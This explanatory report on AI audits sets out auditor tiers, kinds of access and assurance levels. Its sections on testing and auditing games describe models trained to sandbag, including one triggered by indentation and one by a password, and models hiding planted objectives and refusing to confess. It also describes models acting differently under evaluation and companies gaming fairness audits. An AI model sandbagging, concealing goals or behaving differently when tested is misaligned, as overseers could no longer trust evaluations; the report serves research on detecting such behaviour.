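# First-, second- and third-party audits of AI systems

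## What first-, second- and third-party audits are

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated requirements or claims. Writers on the subject classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit, the developer checks its own work. In a second-party audit, the developer gives access to an outsider, who promises confidentiality in return. In a third-party audit, an independent body does the checking and does not need the developer's consent. The labels come from quality management, where the second party was a customer. AI researchers have since redefined them in ways that contradict one another, sometimes in papers that share an author.

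Much of the difficulty with audits arises because developers want to keep secret the things most worth inspecting. Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a reviewer promises not to reveal specified information.

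### Audits, evaluations and assurance

The standard definition of an audit comes from ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 19011 defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which are the requirements the evidence is compared against.

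An evaluation doesn't have to compare its results with a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. It uses "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit, as the paper defines it, draws on both. A qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that other people can trust that the information is accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. For example, an engineer who measures how often a chatbot helps with a cyberattack is carrying out an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once somebody compares the result with the limit in the developer's safety policy and reports the finding to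 people who will rely on it.

Other researchers define an audit by its purpose or its result. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an audit to aim at holding someone accountable for an identifiable system. Its review covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and excludes papers that studied fairness or safety in the abstract. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024), an audit reaches a determination, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment may end in an open-ended list of dangers ranked by seriousness.

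Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pragmatic auditing* that ISO's standards use *auditing* for processes and *evaluating* for products. Under that rule, one can audit how a company builds and releases a chatbot, but not the chatbot itself. The researchers deliberately drop the distinction because the scientific literature on AI mostly ignores it.

Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives to people who did not take part in it. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade it. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company supplies on trust, while at the top level the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible.

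### Where the three parties come from

The numbering is easiest to understand in terms of a sale, where the supplier is the first party, the buyer is the second, and a third party is outside the deal. ISO's definitions follow the same pattern. First-party audits are those that an organisation conducts on itself or that someone else conducts on its behalf. Second-party audits are conducted by parties with an interest in the organisation, especially customers, or by people acting for them, as when a car maker inspects the factory that supplies its brakes. Third-party audits are conducted by independent auditing organisations, such as those that certify conformity to a standard, and by government agencies. The current edition of the ISO standard, which replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026, keeps these categories. ISO's overview of audit types lists certification and statutory audits as third-party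 audits, and audits of outside suppliers as second-party audits.

Because ISO's definition of a first-party audit includes audits done "on behalf of" the organisation, it covers a consultant whom a company hires to examine its own procedures, even though the consultant is an outsider. ISO calls the organisation or person who requests an audit the "audit client", and whether an audit is first-, second- or third-party largely depends on who that client is.

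In ISO's scheme, every auditor has a duty to be discreet about what they learn, so confidentiality does not distinguish the tiers either. Every auditor must also be as independent as circumstances allow. Internal auditors should be independent of the function they audit, though ISO concedes that this may not be possible in a small organisation.

### How AI researchers changed the terms

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stays closest to the original. Its second party is a "contractual counterparty" of the audited company, or someone the counterparty hires, and usually checks that the company keeps to its contract. The paper's AI example is a public body that buys a facial recognition product and has to check it for bias. A third party is an "ostensibly independent" body engaged specifically to audit, typically against existing standards. One of the paper's examples is Business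 for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

In the same year, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) defined the categories differently in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Their second-party auditors are contractors, and their third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with the company they examine. This scheme has no category for customers, who are second parties under ISO's definition. Hired consultants, whom ISO counts as first parties, become second parties, and Business for Social Responsibility moves from third party to second. Their data suggest why the change was attractive. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or close to them, and surveyed the field. Of the 56 respondents who had personally taken part in an audit, 16 had done so as second parties, 12 as first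 parties and 11 as third parties. Paid AI audits had become a trade that needed a name, while customers who inspected their AI suppliers were probably rare.

More writers came to define second-party audits as audits done by contractors. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described them as a service sold by big consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte and by specialist ventures, some of them nonprofit. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) brought the same definition into the debate on EU law in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, and warned that contractors may cater to their clients and so help to "audit-wash" them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, presents the three types as a spectrum of independence, from in-house to contracted to independent. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that second-party auditors may get privileged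 access to internal documents and data, but that their audits may also raise the same doubts about independence as in-house ones.

Other papers divide the field differently. Birhane and colleagues (2024) have only two categories. An internal auditor has some contractual relationship with the audit target, and an external auditor has none. They count as internal even the "independent auditors" whom the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to engage. Raji is a co-author of this paper too, and the three papers each divide the field differently. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an auditor the organisation hires, and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and nonprofits it does not hire. The two 2024 papers agree about the facts, but an auditor engaged under the Digital Services Act is internal in the first and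 external in the second.

Benbouzid and colleagues, two of whom list Volkswagen as their employer, classify audits by how close the auditor is to the team that developed the system. An audit is first-party only if a member of that team carries it out. A different team in the same company is a second party, as is a related organisation or a customer. By this definition, the in-house ethics groups that Costanza-Chock and colleagues give as typical first parties are second parties.

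Lam and colleagues, who include staff of the auditing firm BABL AI, judge an auditor's independence by its conflicts of interest. They consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company, or if it is paid by the company under rigorous safeguards. These could include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by government. They treat an audit by outside contractors without such safeguards as the company assessing itself. Brundage and colleagues also think an auditor under contract can be independent. Their third-party auditors may sign a restrictive NDA, work on site and publish a redacted report, provided that they are free of commercial and political influence.

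| Source | Closest to the developer | In between | Furthest from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | First party: the organisation, or someone acting for it | Second party: a customer or other interested party, or someone acting for it | Third party: an independent auditing body or a public authority |
| Raji and colleagues | First party: the company, on its own products | Second party: a contractual counterparty, or someone it hires | Third party: an ostensibly independent body engaged to audit |
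| Costanza-Chock and colleagues; AI Now Institute; Hartmann and colleagues | First party: an in-house team | Second party: a contractor | Third party: an independent person or body with no contract |
| Benbouzid and colleagues | First party: the developing team | Second party: another team in the same organisation, a related organisation or a customer | Third party: an independent auditor |
| Cen and Alur | Internal: someone from within | External: an independent party that the organisation hires | Third-party: someone it does not hire |
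| Birhane and colleagues | Internal: anyone with a contract with the target | (no category) | External: anyone without one |
| Lam and colleagues | Internal: the company, or contractors without robust safeguards | (no category) | External: no contract, or a paid auditor under rigorous safeguards |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company's own assessment | (no category) | Third party: an independent expert, with or without a contract |

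People disagree about whether a contract with the audited company is enough to stop an auditor from counting as independent. Those who think it is argue that a company uses the contract to control what the auditor does and discloses, and that outsiders can usually find out whether a contract exists. But this test puts a friendly consultant in the same category as an auditor chosen by a government. Judging independence by safeguards avoids that problem, but somebody then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and audit firms have a stake in the answer. BABL AI, for example, performs audits under New York City's law on hiring software, so it benefits from a definition that counts paid auditors as independent. That definition may still be right, and financial auditing relies on it too.

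Researchers disagree about whether work by the most independent third parties counts as auditing. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, it found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Costanza-Chock and colleagues give this analysis as a widely cited example of a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues credit journalists and academics with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but say that such work is not conventionally counted as an audit. Lam and colleagues agree, arguing that an audit requires formal access to the system.

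### One review under every definition

A hypothetical nonprofit reviews a developer's safety practices under an NDA and accepts no fee. Its staff work on the developer's premises, where they can see material that the public cannot. It then publishes a report from which the developer has removed some passages. Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, come close to this case.

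Brundage and colleagues would call this a third-party review, so long as the nonprofit has no conflict of interest. Benbouzid and colleagues would also call it a third-party audit, specifically the kind in which the auditor gets inside information. They distinguish this from a "black box audit", in which the auditor has only the access of an ordinary user.

Under the contractor reading, the nonprofit cannot be a third-party auditor, because an NDA is a contract. That leaves only the second-party category, which also fits badly because nobody has bought a service. Birhane and colleagues would class the nonprofit as an internal auditor, along with the developer's own compliance staff. Under Cen and Alur's definitions, it is an external auditor if an unpaid invitation counts as hiring, and a third-party auditor otherwise.

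Under Raji and colleagues' definitions, the nonprofit is both a third party and internal. It is a third party because it is an independent body engaged to audit, and internal because they classify oversight as internal when there is a direct contractual tie. They anticipate this problem, noting that one reader may consider a hired consultant "third party" while another does not consider the same consultant "external".

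The nonprofit's visit could receive any label in the table, depending on the circumstances. The definition in Lam and colleagues does not clearly cover it. The nonprofit has a contract, so it fails the first test of independence, but the second test concerns auditors paid by the company, and this one is not. Presumably the review is external if the safeguards are in place and self-assessment if they are not. Under ISO's definitions, the label depends on whom the nonprofit is acting for. The audit is first-party if the developer requested it to improve its own controls, second-party if the nonprofit represents people with an interest in the company, and third-party if the nonprofit is an auditing organisation in its own right.

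The party labels are based on employment, contracts and money, so readers can infer very little from them about access or publication. If the developer in this example paid a fee, Cen and Alur's answer would become definite, while Birhane and colleagues would classify the review exactly as before. If the nonprofit tested only the public version of the product, still under its NDA, Benbouzid and colleagues might want a different name for the exercise, but hardly anyone else would. If the developer gave up its right to cut passages from the report, readers might learn much more, but none of the labels would change.

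Two audits of hiring software illustrate the same point, and both were second-party by the contractor definition. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove worked as contractors for pymetrics, whose product screens job candidates. They examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data, and the full method and results appeared at an academic conference. The consultancy ORCAA reviewed documents at HireVue, a similar company, and interviewed people inside and outside it. HireVue required anyone who wanted to read the final report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount the criticism that both companies drew. Researchers wrote an open letter criticizing pymetrics for marketing a "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written. Critics of HireVue objected to the secrecy and said the company had misrepresented the results.

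### Three questions that do the work of the labels

Because of the confusion over terms, Raji and colleagues examine the arrangements behind each audit. They compare audit systems in other industries on five features, from scope to what happens after the report. The answers to three questions largely distinguish the three tiers of AI audit.

The party that chooses an auditor can differ from the party that pays. Birhane and colleagues mention contracted auditors whom a government both selects and pays. In other cases the audited company pays, as it does for the statutory audit of its accounts, and the auditor is still called a third party. An unpaid reviewer who hopes to be invited back also has something to lose by offending the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping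 for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

An auditor's access to a model ranges from black-box, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, to white-box, where the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights. Access to training data, internal documents and staff is separate, and an auditor can have plenty of one kind of access and none of the other. A developer's own team can in principle see everything, whereas an outsider without permission sees what a customer sees. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries gave the auditor some route to confidential information. Outside auditors of AI products have struggled to get such access.

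Sasha Costanza-Chock said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that second-party auditors almost always sign NDAs that bar them from revealing the problems they find, while third-party auditors share their findings but have the least access. In-house teams have the most access but publish little. A redacted report makes some of the findings public, but its value depends largely on who decides what to remove. An auditor may leave out a detail because it would help an attacker. A developer with the final say may remove that same detail or one that is embarrassing, and readers can't tell which. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else. They also report that developers who now grant access to non-public information can substantially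 influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

The rest of this report uses definitions based on these questions. A first-party audit is a developer's audit of its own systems or practices, whether by the team that built the system or a separate internal team. A second-party audit is a review by an outsider, paid or unpaid, who has access by agreement with the developer and owes it confidentiality. This includes the nonprofit above. A third-party audit is a review by an independent body that has a mandate, access or a right to publish that does not depend on the developer's consent, such as a regulator using legal powers or a journalist testing a product on sale.

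Some audits are hard to classify. The Digital Services Act gives platform auditors their mandate, which makes their audits third-party in this sense, although Birhane and colleagues have reason to worry about the auditors' contract with the platform. Confusion more often comes from a looser usage, in which any outside reviewer is a third party. Brundage and colleagues use the term this way, and many of the reviews they call third-party are second-party by the definitions here, because the reviewer sees non-public material on terms that the developer has agreed to.

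## What an auditor needs to see, and what experiments show access is worth

Different audit questions need different kinds of access. A journalist with an ordinary account can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but can't use that account to find out whether the company ignored an internal warning about the advice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the first full description of the kinds of access and the techniques each one allows.

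### Kinds of access and the questions they answer

Black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs, is enough to find out whether a hiring tool scores women below men with the same qualifications, or whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent to a user who claims to be a chemist. One bad answer proves that the failure exists, but good answers prove much less, because the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't tell from the output alone whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking its dangerous answers.

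Grey-box access adds some information from inside the system, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not turn up in a hundred attempts, but an auditor who can read the probabilities doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it.

White-box access gives an auditor full access to a model's weights, its activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input) and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a failure, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful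 examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor may want to know whether a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. A black-box tester can only compare the answers. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than a large number of even-handed answers. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect.

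Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model, including code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor needs this to work out why a failure happened, whether the developer knew about it and what the developer did next. In an appendix on access, Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information, many of which have little to do with how the model works, such as board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use, interviews with staff and even casual conversations. If a developer says it would have held back a model that scored above a certain level of risk, an auditor can't confirm this from the weights but might be able to from the dated test results, the release checklist and an interview with the person who signed it.

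Writers categorize some techniques differently, including fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box, while Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box unless the evaluator can also change the mathematical target of the training. A report that describes its access as "grey-box" therefore needs to list what the auditors could do.

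### What clean tests can establish

The online essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity with an AI agent that reads donor records and sends emails. In 10,000 tests, the agent never leaks a donor's details. How often might it still leak them in use?

Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance of n clean tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%, which would mean about 30,000 failures over 100 million uses.

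The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million tests without a failure, or about 500 a second for a week. Outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Even the 3/n figure is optimistic, since it holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Testing 10,000 rewordings of one question provides far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. Attackers also search for inputs that fail rather than picking them at random. Casper and colleagues conclude that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

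The calculation doesn't hold if the system behaves differently when tested, because the tests then don't limit the failure rate in use. A small formatting change can be enough to trigger the difference. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Oak that does badly at hacking exercises when the list of available tools has the usual four-space indentation, and better when the indentation is two spaces. An evaluator could run a million tests in the usual format without seeing Oak's full ability. The researchers trained Oak to behave this way, but the paper also cites evidence that ordinary frontier models can behave differently under evaluation.

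### How a company can game a black-box audit

A company can create the same gap between test and use without changing its model, by altering the answers it sends to the auditor. Fairness audits are especially vulnerable to this because the auditor often estimates a single figure. A common one is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision.

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and the gap between the two approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so the lender can pass by changing two answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a cheating company must change at least as many answers as the excess gap multiplied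 by the size of the smaller group in the sample. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, changing one answer would be enough.

An auditor can try to catch this by planting queries whose honest answers it already knows, for instance from sending them through the company's public service. With five planted queries, each with an 80% chance of escaping the lender's notice, the auditor has only about a 2% chance of detecting that the lender changed two of 400 answers, according to Godinot and colleagues' formula.

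More reference data may not solve the problem either. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) simulated an auditor who compares the company's answers with a labelled dataset and becomes suspicious when too many look wrong. On US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities, the simulated company could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. If the company knows what the auditor will treat as plausible, as it would with a public dataset, it can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair. Keeping the dataset secret helps, but enlarging it often doesn't. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the concealable gap in only one of the four cases plotted, the easy task of judging whether a celebrity was smiling. On harder tasks, models make many mistakes even without manipulation,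 so a doctored answer looks like an ordinary error.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which an auditor can query only a single interface that the company provides for audits. The auditor then cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The audit certifies only that interface, and the service customers use could be quite different. A journalist posing as a customer has an advantage here over an inspector with an official account. Regulators usually lack this advantage because, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out, current practice requires them to notify platforms before an audit.

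Godinot and colleagues cite a case that Reuters reported in 2025, in which Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

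As a remedy, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor checks. The company first has to answer a large set of queries, and the auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve a random subset of the answers without revealing which ones it took. A company that wants to be confident of passing has to falsify answers across the whole set, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it with the planted queries. In tests on data about credit, reoffending and hate speech, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped little with the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8% of the set and the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 planted queries.

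All of this work assumes the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead considers a platform that cheats by colluding with an auditor, which better access would not prevent.

The theorems and simulations show that companies can cheat easily, but not how often they do. Most of them cover systems that give yes-or-no answers, so their numbers don't apply directly to chatbots, which have no single rate for an auditor to estimate or a company to fix.

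### Auditing games

If a model's outputs are easy to arrange, access to its internals should be very useful to an auditor. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), and then trained it not to reveal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This was good evidence that auditors can uncover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and luck.

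Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game about models that sandbag, or perform below their real ability. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Oak and Cedar, sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task unless a password appeared at the start of the input. The red team included the three harmless models to cause false alarms. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model with idle layers added to make it look large.

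The blue team of three or four people had the models' weights but no information about their training. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to look for signs of deception. It could not train the models or use gradients. The team judged one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models, and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

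In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration restored its hidden performance, and the team's estimate that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the harmless models. But it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two right out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin.

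Permission to train the models clearly helped, at least with Cedar, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Access to the weights helped less than one might expect in the first phase, because the team didn't trust its probes enough to rely on them. The probes had correctly flagged deception in a sandbagging model but had also given false alarms. The team also ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, which later analysis suggested would probably have exposed it.

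The game's rules also barred the blue team from working out which original model each of the five came from, even though knowing this might have settled the matter fastest. An honest record of the models' origins would have shown that Cedar was a large model scoring like a small one, and that the suspicious model with idle layers really was small. A real auditor with outside-the-box access could ask for such a record, though a developer that was sandbagging on purpose could forge it.

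One blue team and ten models, counting those in a practice round, are far too few to estimate how often auditors would catch sandbagging in general. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this and add that sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier or harder to detect than the kind they planted.

AuditBench avoids the small samples by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in two ways. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

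When the agent could only chat with the model and set its instructions, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, with a second AI system generating many different openings. The next two best tools were also black-box. One made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other made it begin its reply with chosen words. White-box tools did worse. They helped modestly with some of the easier models, but one that altered a model's activations to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models produced false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults the models didn't have.

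This result is about one agent and its tools, so it doesn't refute the argument that black-box access isn't enough. Casper and colleagues describe what a skilled auditor could do with a model's internals, whereas the AuditBench agent was often poor at using what it had. When it could use the raw-text tool without the second system's help, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. An auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools, so one who chooses well between them would never do worse by having both.

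"Black-box" access here also includes more than an ordinary user has. The best-performing tools need an interface that accepts raw text or lets the auditor write part of the model's reply. A journalist with a chat window has neither, so the 58.0% figure is more encouraging for an auditor with the developer's cooperation than for one without it.

The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nobody knows whether real misbehaviour in a frontier model would resemble the easy cases or the hard ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely over long training. Their main results also come from a single base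 model.

In most of these games, the players know that somebody has planted something, or at least that some of the models are suspect. An auditor of a commercial model has no assurance that there is anything to find, has to decide when to stop looking, and may never learn whether a clean verdict was right.

### What training data can and cannot reveal

Neither the AuditBench agent nor the British blue team could read the models' training data, so neither experiment measured how much the data would have helped. In AuditBench they would have helped a lot, because half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. An auditor could have identified the behaviour by reading a few of those documents. Any experiment with a planted behaviour is likely to exaggerate the value of training data in this way, because real developers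 don't usually write down a model's flaws before training it.

Auditors can answer some questions only by examining the training data. Casper and colleagues describe audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and sexual material, including content related to child abuse, which earlier users had overlooked. An auditor may need the data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted work lawfully, or to look for poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the hope that a model will learn from it. The data can also show whether a model was trained on the questions in a test, in which case a high score on that test means little.

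When an auditor is studying a model's behaviour, information about its training data is mostly useful for deciding what to test. Charnock and colleagues sort disclosure into three levels. At the lowest, the developer names the topics and websites it excluded and any dual-use subjects it included (those with both peaceful and harmful applications, such as virology). At the middle level, it states what share of the data is dual-use and estimates how much got past its filters. At the highest, it gives a full breakdown, explains how it selected and generated data, and allows controlled searches. An evaluator who learns that a filter let through a lot of virology can spend more of a short visit testing for dangerous biological knowledge. The evaluator still has to find out whether the model learned the material and whether its safeguards hold.

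A model's behaviour can also be hard to predict even when an auditor has read its training data carefully. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, showing that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave across a broad range of others. The red team trained Cedar on material that included school mathematics problems, ordinary chat logs and educational web pages, and a list of these sources would not have alarmed anyone. But the training method taught Cedar to copy a weaker model when the password was missing. An auditor would have needed the training code or the processed examples to discover this, so a developer that discloses its datasets but not its methods could leave out what an auditor needs to find such a problem.

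Auditors who can't get the training data can sometimes recover hints of it from the model. One AuditBench behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everybody else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing.

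### What each assurance level takes on trust

Every kind of access leaves something unchecked, so a reader of an audit needs to know what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What can escape the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, some reasoning text and word probabilities, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
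| AAL-2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, parts of the training data, logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, the training data and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
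| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; hardware that can prove what it has run, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mainly in the kind of evidence used. An AAL-1 auditor may read that a company tested a model for dangerous abilities, while an AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of those tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The scope also widens from one system towards the company. Brundage and colleagues stress that an audit can be right about a company's flagship product and still mislead, because the company may also run internal models with fewer safeguards, or protect its public service well but its stored weights badly.

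They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but they call the uncertainty very high. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is confirming that the company has left nothing out, because testing the models it has disclosed can't reveal a hidden one. The most promising approach is to account for all of the company's computing power, so that a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the records, but this is technically hard. Developers would also have to open their most valuable secrets to outsiders for years. Secure enclaves and similar tools for inspecting a model without copying it have so far handled only small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 also requires hardware that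 can certify its own activity and physical tests for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

The scale is a proposal, and nobody has measured whether audits at each level catch what they should. The auditing games give some reason to think AAL-2 is harder to achieve than it looks. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to use model internals to investigate sandbagging, but in the first phase of its game, the British blue team cleared Cedar despite having full access to the weights, 160 person-hours and specialist knowledge.

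Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale with confusingly similar names, AL1 to AL3. It grades the access a developer gives, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information, rather than confidence in the conclusion.

### What each tier gets to see

In practice, auditors' access depends heavily on their relationship with the developer. The table uses this report's definitions of the three tiers and divides third parties by whether they have legal powers.

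| Tier | What it usually has | What its claims need | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | Every kind of access, in principle | Full test results and records, and enough time to act on them | A way for outsiders to confirm that the team looked everywhere and reported what it found |
| Second-party | Black-box access, sometimes before release; in the better cases also reasoning text, versions without refusals and selected documents | For claims about a model, internals, fine-tuning and several weeks; for claims about a company, logs, decision records and interviews | Training data, most internals, time, and any right to access if the developer refuses |
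| Third-party without legal powers | The product on sale | For claims about how the product treats users, many realistic queries that the company can't recognise as tests | Unreleased models, internals, company records, and any assurance that the product won't change during the tests |
| Third-party with legal powers | Whatever the law allows, often after advance notice and through channels that the company controls | A second source to check the company's answers against, and the expertise to use what it receives | Surprise, and often prompt delivery of the data |

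The second-party row describes what most people mean by an outside audit of a frontier model, and the shortage of access there is severe. Brundage and colleagues reported at the start of 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. They knew of a few deeper reviews, by government institutes in the UK and the US and by the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. Even those, to their knowledge, went no further than tests through an interface, some documents, reasoning text, versions of a model without refusals, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Charnock and colleagues mention one such assurance, in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, a claim METR had no way to check.

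Developers have since promised more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, notes that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting evaluators and giving them nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. That would fill much of the last column in the second-party row, although the access would still depend on the developer's agreement.

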